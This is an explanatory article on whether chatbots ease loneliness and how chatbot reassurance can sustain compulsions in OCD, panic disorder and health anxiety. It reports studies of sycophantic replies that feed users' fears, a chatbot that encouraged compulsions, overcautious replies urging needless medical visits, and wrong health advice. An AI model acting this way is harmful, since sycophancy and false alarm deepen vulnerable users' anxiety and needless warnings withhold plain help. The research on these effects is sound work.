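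Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. If feeling heard were enough to reduce loneliness for good, Sam should have done at least as well as a stranger. Li suggests that the students lacked a chance to give something back. They responded to care with care more often when texting a person, and being useful to somebody may be part of what makes people feel they matter. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley argues instead that people don't get a sense of being known by a chatbot. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, may turn up in the same lecture, know about a party or be just as homesick.

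The researchers point out that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. University students also have many chances to meet others, and a chatbot might do more for people who have few.

The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), tested the kind of chatbot that most people use. It studied French adults, 12,365 of them according to Osmonbekov. The researchers asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. People asked to talk to AI generally found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier than the control group. Their life satisfaction fell, and they reported more depressed feelings, ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

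This is strong evidence about direction, because chance alone decided who was asked to use AI, but the effect may have been small. When they registered the trial, Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, and about 12,000 a difference of 0.05. Suppose that scores on the 3-to-9 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations would then be a tenth of a point, equivalent to one person in ten moving from "some of the time" to "often" on a single item. The true effect may be larger, but a trial of this size could detect an effect that few individuals would notice.

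We also can't tell how much of the harm came from the AI. Participants were instructed to discuss personal matters every day, which may have led some to dwell on problems they would otherwise have left alone. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have shown whether the chatbot had any effect beyond that of daily reflection. People who choose to confide in a chatbot may also respond differently from those who do so as part of a survey.

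Two studies of companion chatbots found no such harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health. But by the same arithmetic as in the French registration, a trial this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so this result is compatible with the French one.

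The other study had a better outcome. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes Chinese students with high levels of loneliness who followed a plan for using Replika. They regularly told it how they felt, had deep conversations with it and completed its psychological assessments. After one, three and five months, they were less lonely than a control group that had access to counselling and health education events. This suggests that chatbots can sometimes bring lasting relief. However, the students were much lonelier than average and followed a structured programme, which might have helped partly by getting them to reflect regularly on their feelings. The result may not apply to people who simply open ChatGPT whenever they feel low.

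### A year of surveys

Few people would let researchers decide for a year whether they may talk to a chatbot, so longer studies mostly follow people who make that choice themselves. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months.

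*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In each survey, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so each time. Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

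People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use of chatbots had increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

With the broader measure, feeling less socially connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use is less likely to shift it within months. That explanation is plausible, but the result for isolation could also have been partly a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

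### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers often analyse surveys like these with a cross-lagged model, in which each of two things at one time helps to predict the other at a later time. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

L₂ = a × L₁ + b × U₁ + e

U₂ = c × U₁ + d × L₁ + f

L is loneliness, U is social use of chatbots, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark two surveys taken four months apart. Both L and U are measured in standard deviations from the average, so a value of 1 is well above average. The values a and c show how much loneliness and chatbot use, respectively, persist from one survey to the next. The cross-lagged effects are b, which links earlier use to later loneliness, and d, which links earlier loneliness to later use. The terms e and f cover everything else that affects the later answers.

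Suppose that a and c are 0.6 and that b and d are 0.05. These values are invented, but they fit Folk's description of two small effects of similar size. Ana and Ben are both averagely lonely at the first survey, so L₁ is 0 for each of them. Ana's chatbot use is average (0), and Ben's is one standard deviation higher (1). The model predicts:

Ana's later loneliness = 0.6 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0

Ben's later loneliness = 0.6 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

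Ben should therefore be very slightly lonelier than Ana four months later. His use should have dropped to 0.6, because unusual behaviour moves towards the average in the model. Putting these values into the equations again gives him a loneliness of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.06 at the third survey, and about 0.05 at the fourth.

Effects in both directions need not create a spiral. In the example, Ben's extra use makes him a little lonelier, and his loneliness makes him use chatbots a little more, but each round adds less than fades away. With equal values like these, the loop would grow only if persistence and the cross-lagged effect added up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.65. Even if Ben kept his use one standard deviation above average indefinitely, his loneliness would level off at 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.125. Folk thinks the results suggest a feedback loop but cautioned 404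 Media against calling it a spiral.

### Why the model does not prove cause

A cross-lagged model improves on a single survey because it accounts for how lonely people were at the start. If lonely people use chatbots more, a single survey will find that chatbot users are lonelier, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. The model instead compares people who started out equally lonely.

It can still mislead when something else affects both chatbot use and loneliness. If Ben's closest friend announces in March that she is emigrating in June, he might start talking to ChatGPT about it in April and be lonely by August. His chatbot use came before his loneliness, but her decision to emigrate caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as relocations, breakups and new relationships, and these did not predict more chatbot use. But such a list could easily miss a friend's move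 or a slow falling-out.

Another problem is that a single question about isolation measures loneliness only roughly, so two people may give the same answer even though one is lonelier. If the lonelier person turns to chatbots for that reason and gives a higher answer at the next survey, the statistical model's estimate of the chatbot's effect will include some loneliness she already had at the first survey.

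The simplest form of the model also mixes two comparisons. b may be positive because people become lonelier after using chatbots more than they usually do, or because people who always use chatbots a lot are also becoming lonelier. More elaborate versions separate the two by giving each person their own baseline, but they can't remove the influence of events like the friend's departure.

For these reasons, the year-long study would be fairly weak evidence of harm by itself. The French trial makes it more convincing because it found an effect in the same direction and used random assignment to rule out this sort of explanation. But the trial lasted only four weeks, so no experiment has yet shown what a year of chatbot use does.

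### Whether short relief and later loneliness conflict

The findings of the short experiments and the longer studies are mostly compatible. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a conversation, while most of the later studies asked about longer periods. A chat can improve someone's mood for an evening without changing the rest of their month, which is roughly what happened to Jessie's users and to the students who talked to Sam.

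Pleasant chats alone wouldn't make people lonelier, but they could if they replaced time with friends. Suppose each chat makes an evening slightly better, but twice a month someone chats with ChatGPT instead of going to dinner with a friend. If the dinners would have done more good than all the chats together, that person will be lonelier that month, even though every conversation felt pleasant. Folk suspects this kind of trade-off, and Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving but a poor replacement for meals. The French results fit this explanation, since people enjoyed the conversations and also ate alone more often, but they don't confirm it, because people who became lonelier for some other reason might also have stayed at home.

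If this account is right, the effect of a chatbot should depend on what it replaces. Many users have human company that a chatbot could replace. Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who use AI for emotional support or companionship have more active social lives than average but still feel lonely. Someone awake at two in the morning, or housebound with few visitors, would give up much less by talking to a chatbot. That might explain why very lonely students did well with Replika. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such a fall is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since loneliness also fell among people in the week-long American study who never talked to Jessie. Dunn considers the effect on severely lonely people unknown and urgent to study.

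Some conversations with a chatbot may lead to human contact. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the chatbot's supportive manner did not seem to make the real exchange disappointing. Dunn thinks the AI mainly helped people work out how to begin.

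## Reassurance and the return of doubt

The relief that lonely people get from a chatbot often fades by the next day, and relief from a worry can fade within minutes. A good answer usually settles a doubt, but some people need to ask again almost at once, and each answer makes them more likely to ask another question. Psychologists have studied this pattern closely in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) reports that about 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives. People with the disorder have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do certain things (compulsions) to relieve the distress. Seeking reassurance can be a compulsion, and a chatbot will give reassurance at any hour.

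### The reassurance loop

In an invented example, Clara has OCD and lives with her brother. They leave the house together one morning.

1. On the bus, Clara doubts whether she locked the front door.
2. She pictures a burglary that would be her fault, and her distress rises.
3. She texts her brother to ask whether she locked it.
4. He replies that he saw her turn the key.
5. Her distress drops within seconds.
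6. Because asking worked so well, she is more likely to do it next time.
7. Before she reaches her stop, she wonders whether the key turned all the way, and the loop starts again.

Psychologists call the process behind the sixth step negative reinforcement, which means that an action becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to harm. People learn to take painkillers for headaches in the same way.

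Asking also prevents Clara from learning that her distress would fall on its own. Suppose it starts at 8 out of 10 and would fall to 3 within 40 minutes if she did nothing. Her brother's reply brings it down to 2 in one minute, so she never sees the slower fall and goes on believing that only an answer can end the distress.

Her brother's answer was true and useful, but it did not reassure Clara for long, because she wants to be certain that nothing will go wrong and nobody can promise her that. According to research cited in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026), people with OCD seek reassurance persistently, often covertly, and ask for more when an answer doesn't seem certain enough. Repeated checking can also make people less confident that a danger has passed.

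### Why exposure therapy leaves doubts unanswered

Exposure and response prevention, usually shortened to exposure therapy, is the psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence. Patients deliberately face whatever triggers their obsessions and resist the compulsion. Clara would lock the door once and leave without asking anyone about it, taking no more risk than anyone else who locks a door and goes to work.

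Researchers used to explain the treatment mainly by habituation, meaning that fear fades as people get used to what they fear. Many now favour inhibitory learning, the theory that therapy builds a second, safer association alongside Clara's existing one between leaving home and disaster, and competes with it. The new association forms when events contradict her predictions, which psychologists call expectancy violation.

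Before leaving, for instance, Clara might write down that there is a 60% chance of a burglary and that she will be unable to work until she gets home. By noon she has finished a report, and that evening she finds nothing missing, so neither prediction came true. If she had texted her brother from the bus, she would not have tested the second prediction, and she could have credited his reply for her calm morning.

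Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a patient's surroundings leave in place. A patient who can tolerate doubt may still learn little if someone answers every question immediately. Zaboski and colleagues leave it to clinicians to judge how much friction a patient needs, and don't think more is always better.

### A brother who gets tired and a chatbot that does not

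For a few weeks, Clara's brother answers every text. Then he misses some because he is in meetings, and the fourth question in a morning irritates him. One evening he tells her that the texts seem to be making things worse. Clinicians call his replies accommodation, which means taking part in someone's compulsions or helping them avoid what they fear. When relatives do this, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well, though relatives probably also accommodate more when symptoms are already bad. His limits are unpleasant for Clara, but they give her chances to find out that her distress falls without a reply. Her therapist can also ask him to stop answering as part of the treatment.

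Clara turns to ChatGPT instead. It cannot know whether her door is locked, but it explains that people rarely remember routine actions and that she very probably locked it. She asks whether the bolt could have missed the frame, and it describes how that would have felt as she turned the key. She asks whether this is true of old locks too. Every reply arrives in seconds and addresses the exact doubt she has just raised.

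If her brother answered two questions each morning and the chatbot answers twelve, asking now brings her relief 60 times in a working week instead of ten, and each time strengthens the habit. Her brother no longer gets her texts, so he may think she is getting better.

### Three ways chatbots could interfere with treatment

Zaboski and colleagues, who work in psychiatry at Yale University, propose that chatbots can undermine exposure therapy in three ways.

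The first way a chatbot's reassurance could do harm is by seeming certain. Zaboski and colleagues compare this reassurance to a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated trigger that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot exaggerates reassurance in a similar way because it answers fluently where a relative would hesitate or reach the limits of their knowledge. Users can also rephrase the question or regenerate the reply until the reply addresses their particular doubt. Chatbots often hedge, though, and the researchers accept that hedging should reduce this harm. They also accept that an update can change how a product behaves without notice.

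The second is sycophancy. Suppose a patient asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. They could not, but a sycophantic chatbot may go along with the fear, list remote possibilities and add something soothing. Such a reply reassures the patient while supporting their fear. "Very unlikely" calms them for a moment, but "except in rare cases" gives them something new to ask about. A therapist instead tries to arrange experiences that contradict the patient's prediction.

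The third is unlimited accommodation. A chatbot takes over the relative's role of giving reassurance, but it does not reliably recognise that its answers may be sustaining a disorder, and a therapist can't involve it in treatment as they could the relative.

The argument is strongest for OCD. It applies fairly well to body dysmorphic disorder, because people preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance can upload photographs for a chatbot to judge as often as they like. It applies much less to compulsive hair pulling and skin picking, where relief comes mainly from the physical act rather than from what a person or chatbot says.

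Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens inhibitory learning. Their case rests on the similarity between what chatbots do and what accommodating relatives do. To make it testable, they set out six predictions and the results that would count against them:

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | Follow the same people through similar worries and time their next request | The urge takes as long or longer to return after a chatbot's answer |
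| Speed, certainty, close fit and repeatability cause the effect, whoever answers | Vary each property separately through one channel | The properties make no difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
| Sycophantic replies weaken expectancy violation | Give a validating or a non-committal reply between a patient's prediction and the outcome | Patients revise their fears equally after both |
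| Cutting chatbot reassurance helps as much as cutting family accommodation | Randomly add limits on chatbot use to exposure therapy | Patients do no better than with exposure therapy alone |
| Chatbot use helps explain who improves in therapy, beyond how well patients follow it | Track patients weekly during treatment | The link disappears after accounting for how well they follow the treatment |
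| The purpose of chatbot use predicts improvement better than its amount | Compare ratings of purpose with counts of questions and time | The counts predict just as well or better |

Comparing how soon the urge for reassurance returns could be misleading, because people may turn to a chatbot only after a relative has refused to answer, when the urge is already strong. That alone could make the urge seem to return sooner after chatbot reassurance. The fourth test could show that limiting chatbot use helps. To show that it helps as much as changing a family's behaviour, some patients would need to receive that treatment instead.

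Occasional answers may also create a more stubborn habit than unlimited ones. Actions that bring a reward only some of the time often persist longer once the rewards stop, and Clara's brother rewards her this way when he gives in on some mornings.

Undisclosed chatbot use could distort other research too. If a patient in a trial of exposure therapy asks a chatbot for reassurance after every exercise and does not improve, the researchers may conclude that the therapy failed. Zaboski and colleagues recommend that trials record which chatbot and version each participant uses, any switch or update during the study, and what the participant uses it for.

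### What people with OCD report

Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, searched a Reddit community about the disorder for "AI" or "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 posts. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, 35 described obsessions about it (such as a fear that it would destroy the world), and 38 discussed other matters. Some posts fell into more than one group.

The compulsions were asking for reassurance, confessing something to hear that it was acceptable, and asking the chatbot to make decisions. Many posters knew they were performing a compulsion and wanted help to stop. One found ChatGPT harder to resist than Google because it could address the specifics of a worry. Several used a chatbot to avoid repeatedly asking family or friends. One of them thought their friends believed the poster had improved, when the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead.

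Chatbots also gave some people new things to worry about. One poster had found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT, then realised that the conversations were not private and panicked when they could find no way to delete them. AI answers in ordinary web searches drew another poster into new obsessions.

One poster did find it helpful, saying that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of a spiral. The chatbots also behaved differently from one another. Another poster said ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while a third said a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

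Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD. The posts show that some people feel harmed, but people are more likely to write to an OCD forum when they are struggling, and nobody measured whether their symptoms had worsened. Barkhuff also classified the posts alone. The analysis is much better evidence of what AI-related compulsions look like than of how common they are.

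Results from tests with simulated users are more favourable. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people with five kinds of psychological vulnerability and try to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots. A second model rated the replies. Across 810 conversations, the chatbots gave the least worrying replies to simulated OCD users. They also did best when users of any kind mainly wanted reassurance or quick relief. They did worse when a simulated OCD user sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action.

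These results don't rule out the harm that Zaboski and colleagues describe. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, and only 27 of the 810 involved both OCD and a wish for reassurance. A chatbot could answer Clara sensibly in all ten exchanges and still help maintain her habit by answering again the next day.

A case from Canada shows how such a habit can grow in someone without OCD. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Over the next two years she also asked it whether a message sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest, and whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together.

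Hailey knew that chatbots can be sycophantic, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers, but then sought reassurance that it hadn't, asking, "Are you just saying that?" Asking for predictions about her graduate school applications made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop. She felt more confident while using ChatGPT, but over time she became less confident in her own judgement. Armstrong used no standard questionnaires and cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Hailey had often doubted herself and sought reassurance from people long before she used it.

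*Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 American adults who said they had OCD. University of Southern California researchers conducted the interviews in 2024 to study health technology in general, and their guide contained only one question about AI, so the evidence here is limited. One participant described searching Google and Reddit for situations like their own to get reassurance. Another relied heavily on an AI tool designed for mental health support, and contrasted it with a clinician who had been dismissive when diagnosing them.

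*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, reports that many participants valued reassurance from a human clinician and thought AI could not replace it. That is partly an ordinary wish for a good therapist, but the researchers note that reassurance seeking is a feature of OCD, so what participants most valued may not always have been good for them. Participants also worried that AI gives false information. That worry could lead someone who can't bear uncertainty to avoid chatbots, or to ask them the same question repeatedly.

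More direct evidence may come from surveys. The University of Chicago's *Notification of Exempt Determination* (2025) cleared the psychiatrist Jon Grant to begin a pilot study of chatbot use in OCD in December 2025, but the university does not appear to have published results. The psychologist Logan Smith is running another survey, *OCD, Suicide, AI*, to test whether seeking reassurance from AI is associated with more severe symptoms. Neither survey alone could show whether using chatbots this way leads to more severe symptoms or results from them.

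### Three years of panic attacks

The most detailed record of reassurance from a chatbot comes from one man with panic disorder (recurrent, sudden attacks of intense fear). In *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), the first author, a technology researcher in his twenties, examines his own use of ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. He reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms from 87 conversations, health records, and accounts from professionals and from friends or family. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of those episodes. Checking and reassurance can keep both panic disorder and OCD going, although they are different disorders.

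Reassurance sometimes helped him carry on. In March 2026, news of a sudden death made him afraid of his heart rate after exercise. He found ChatGPT's replies reassuring, took his prescribed medication, felt better and went back to work. Because he also took the medication, it is unclear how much the replies helped.

An explanation could also have a lasting effect. He once feared that numb hands and feet meant a stroke, and ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He was calmer when the numbness returned, and he does not recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. However, breathing into a paper bag also came up in that conversation, and current guidance advises against it.

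At other times, an answer restarted the checking. In May 2024, he told ChatGPT during an attack that he had taken his medication, and it listed serious reactions to watch for. His fear of the attack was easing, but he now had new bodily signs to monitor. In January 2026, ChatGPT gave him criteria for deciding, after two or three days, whether he could stop monitoring his blood pressure. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said yes and supplied more criteria.

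ChatGPT sometimes challenged the man's repeated checking. In one episode, he reported reading after reading until his blood pressure was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed out that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then disclosed that he had taken more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The records do not show whether he stopped after that. Across the 636 replies with one main function, ChatGPT mainly tried to interrupt his checking in 97 (15%) and mainly reassured him in 114 (18%). This is evidence that chatbots do not always go along with a compulsion, though the man's detailed reports helped make the pattern visible.

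He began calling friends and family much less during attacks. One of them had told him that they sometimes worried and slept badly for days, so ChatGPT let him seek repeated reassurance without guilt. But people who knew him also did things he hadn't asked for, such as suggesting he take off the watch he kept checking. His counsellor worried that ChatGPT might agree with him too readily, and that he might withdraw from people if he used it instead of counselling.

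His full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years. During that time he also saw his counsellor every month, took medication and learned more about panic, so the study can't show what ChatGPT contributed. He coded all the conversations himself, and few patients have his technical knowledge or such good access to care.

### Telling ordinary reassurance from the compulsive kind

Most reassurance does no harm. Someone who worries that their passport expires too soon for a trip can ask a chatbot, check the official rule and book the flight. They needed a fact, and once they have it they have no reason to ask again.

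To distinguish compulsive reassurance-seeking from using a chatbot as a tool, Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking a patient, "How do you know when to stop?" A person using it as a tool stops when the task is done, while a person seeking compulsive reassurance stops when an answer feels right. In *ChatOCD*, a clinician writing for the American mental health provider Sheppard Pratt describes using AI in both ways. She used it as a tool to compare pillows, and compulsively to track her child's sleep and seek reassurance about it.

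Another sign of compulsive use is that people often rephrase a question they have already had answered, and feel less relief the more they ask. They may become very distressed if they can't ask, or keep asking although they know it isn't helping, as Hailey did. They may also hide how much they ask, or lose sleep and working time to it.

The amount of use is a much weaker sign of compulsion. Someone can ask a chatbot fifty questions while planning a wedding without any compulsion, and Hailey could go days without ChatGPT when little in her life was uncertain. The subject of a question is also a poor guide, because a compulsive question may concern a real danger. The man with panic disorder had good reason to seek medical help when a symptom was unlike his earlier attacks. His psychiatrist warned that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely should first consider age, existing illness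 and especially the risk of heart disease.

Zaboski and colleagues are developing a 20-to-30-minute clinical interview to rate five aspects of chatbot use: emotional reliance, reassurance and checking, belief that the chatbot has a mind, trust in what it says, and what the person has given up for it. Interviewers record hours of use but don't count them in the scores. Nobody yet knows how reliable the interview is, and the signs above rest mainly on clinical reasoning about OCD.

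### Applying exposure therapy to chatbot use

In the treatment that Zaboski and colleagues propose, Clara would first learn how ChatGPT fits into her reassurance loop. She would then record what prompted each use, what she asked and how she felt afterwards. Next she would practise waiting before she asks, and examine her belief that she must be completely certain before she can get on with her day.

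After that she would work through increasingly difficult steps. At first she might allow herself one question about the door, with no follow-ups or rephrasing. Later she would make small decisions before consulting ChatGPT, then without consulting it, and eventually do the same with more important decisions. After each step, she and her therapist would compare what she had feared with what happened.

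Clara could also instruct ChatGPT to decline requests for reassurance, but chatbots follow such instructions imperfectly, and she could open a new chat without them. She might also start repeatedly checking that the instruction still works, which would be a new compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues therefore treat settings as an addition to the practical exercises. They also warn that a patient who stops asking a chatbot may turn to search engines, forums or relatives instead. Nobody has tested whether these steps are practical, acceptable to patients or effective.

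Treatment does not aim to remove chatbots from a patient's life. Clara may need ChatGPT to draft emails, and a plan that left her unable to write one would create a new problem. She could even use it in therapy. One of the Californian interviewees thought AI would be good at writing scripts for exposure exercises. Writing a script once and then using it would support the treatment, but revising it until it felt "just right" would be another way of avoiding doubt.

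## Uncertainty about health, other people and decisions

A correct answer is enough for someone who asks a chatbot whether a medicine can cause a dry cough. If the same person asks whether their own cough will turn out to be serious, reading can narrow the possibilities, but finding out takes an examination or waiting to see how the cough develops. People with OCD may keep asking until they feel certain, but everyone has some doubts that information can't resolve.

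Most worries contain both sorts of question, as these invented examples show:

| Worry about | Information can settle | Information cannot settle | What a chatbot can still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symptom | Can this medicine cause a cough? | Is my cough serious? | Likely causes, and signs that call for a doctor |
| Another person | Is "as I said before" often a reproach? | Was my manager annoyed when she wrote it? | Other readings, and a tactful way to ask her |
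| A decision | How much notice must I give? | Will I be happier in the new job? | Options, drawbacks and a small first step |

A chatbot answers different kinds of questions equally quickly and fluently, so a guess about a manager's mood can seem as reliable as the rule on notice periods.

### Questions to a casual-chat bot in the pandemic

People talked to chatbots about facts and fears before ChatGPT existed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many discussed the virus with SimSimi, a casual chatbot that dates from 2002 and was closer to a companion app than to a general-purpose chatbot. SimSimi searched more than 114 million earlier conversations for a reply that fitted the user's message. It did not compose replies or look anything up, so it was a poor source of news about a new disease.

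*User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chin, Lima and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,782 messages from 2020 and 2021. The users lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Malaysia and the Philippines, and wrote mostly in English. The researchers searched for words such as "covid", "lockdown" and "mask", and combined each matching message with the ones before and after it to make 6,594 three-message blocks. Software sorted the blocks into 18 topics, which the researchers grouped into five themes.

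| Theme | Share of blocks | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the chatbot | 30.6% | Whether SimSimi knew of the virus (10.3%), its opinions (5.8%), the current situation (5.1%), cases and deaths (5.0%), quarantine (4.4%) |
| Preventive behaviour | 25.3% | Lockdowns (5.5%), distancing (5.5%), masks (5.4%), avoiding infection (4.9%), vaccines (4.0%) |
| The outbreak | 16.4% | Spread of the virus (12.4%), Wuhan (4.0%) |
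| Physical and psychological impact | 16.0% | Fear (5.7%), symptoms (5.6%), deaths (4.7%) |
| People and daily life | 11.7% | Small talk (5.8%), effects on individuals (3.7%), good wishes (2.2%) |

Chin and colleagues conclude that many people treated SimSimi as a source of information, although its makers designed it for small talk, but the topics support a weaker claim. A third of the questions were mainly about whether SimSimi had heard of the virus, and others were about what it thought or how it was spending quarantine, which people ask to start a conversation. The two topics most clearly about facts, the current situation and the number of cases and deaths, made up about a tenth of all blocks.

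Users often expressed worry even when asking factual questions. Blocks about cases and deaths contained more negative words than positive ones, and questions about whether SimSimi knew of the virus tended to contain anxious words. One user reported a fever that had started three days earlier and added, "I'm not really fine." Talk about masks was angry, talk about fear was anxious and sad, and small talk was mostly cheerful.

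Only the United States, Malaysia and the Philippines had enough blocks of text to compare. Negative words made up 1.52% of the text in American blocks, 1.35% in Malaysian ones and 1.10% in Philippine ones. For positive words, the figures were 0.96%, 1.13% and 1.27%. Only the differences between the United States and the Philippines were statistically significant, and they were small. A block averaged 12 words, so American users wrote roughly one more negative word than Philippine users in every 20 blocks. American users also used more angry words than users in the other two countries, but the use of words for anxiety and sadness did not differ clearly. The researchers had already removed abusive and sexually explicit messages, which probably hid some of the anger.

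### When looking up symptoms raises anxiety

Cyberchondria is excessive or repeated searching for health information online that makes a person more anxious. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety, from a pooled analysis of earlier studies. This correlation is strong, but part of it may arise because both definitions include distress about health. It also does not show whether searching causes anxiety or anxious people search more.

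In a 2016 study of online symptom checking, people with high health anxiety felt more anxious afterwards, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved.

Chatbots could plausibly make cyberchondria worse. In *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues (2026) point out that quick, personal answers make it easy to ask again, and that the same question can get different answers at different times. A user who notices the difference has a new reason to doubt. They offer this account as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet established that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

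Chatbots could also help people judge how serious a symptom is. A web search for "headache" may list brain tumours beside dehydration, while a chatbot can ask how long the headache has lasted and explain which cause is more likely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms, many of whom said it helped them judge how serious an illness was. The researchers then surveyed 546 people, and those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported more often that AI helped them stay calm and see symptoms in proportion.

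That link is weak evidence of a benefit, because people who like a tool tend to credit it with all kinds of good effects. The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, so it left out anyone a chatbot had wrongly persuaded not to see one in that time.

A chatbot depends on the user's description of a symptom, which worry may already have shaped. The man with panic attacks in the study by Pan and colleagues interpreted his sensations through earlier experiences before he asked ChatGPT about them. A racing heart, for example, could remind him of a past emergency department visit.

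### False comfort and false alarm

False comfort is the more obvious danger, because a person who needs urgent care may not seek it. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports on a British-led study from 2026 in which chatbots gave no better health guidance than traditional sources. Rebecca Payne of Oxford University, one of the researchers, warned that chatbots can give wrong diagnoses and miss urgent cases. Newer models may do better. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI responds to similar research by saying it has phased out the model tested, and cites internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

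A doctor could correct a chatbot's false reassurance if the patient mentioned it. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, of whom 519 had used AI before a medical visit. Of those 519, 428 (82.5%) said they had not told a doctor about it. The survey did not check whether each of them had then seen a doctor they could have told, and only 235 of the 428 said that AI had never led them to give up a visit. The other 193 had given one up, could not remember or preferred not to answer. The researchers recruited through Instagram, starting from an account about AI, so these shares probably don't hold for Poles in general.

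False alarms get less attention. In *Position*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that overcautious replies can harm people with OCD or health anxiety by giving them new things to check. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, wrote 21 questions about very small risks, based on their own past or imagined worries. In August 2025 the team put these questions to the public versions of three chatbots, and one researcher labelled the replies.

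| Replies to 21 questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Recommended an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Stressed the worst outcomes | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Offered help with anxiety | 0 | 5 | 5 |

One question came from a user who wasn't sure whether a dog that passed close by had touched them. Gemini told the user to treat any skin exposed to saliva and to contact medical authorities at once about rabies. ChatGPT and Qwen called the risk very low, but neither addressed the possibility that the user might be anxious. Another question came from someone with chest pain. Doctors had found it harmless more than 20 times and had advised the person to stop seeking reassurance. Gemini suggested seeing a doctor if the person was worried. ChatGPT advised against going to an emergency department, suggested ways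 to manage the anxiety and named the circumstances that would change its advice.

ChatGPT and Qwen reassured the user outright in about half of their replies. This avoids alarming the user, but it may reinforce a compulsive loop, just as a warning can.

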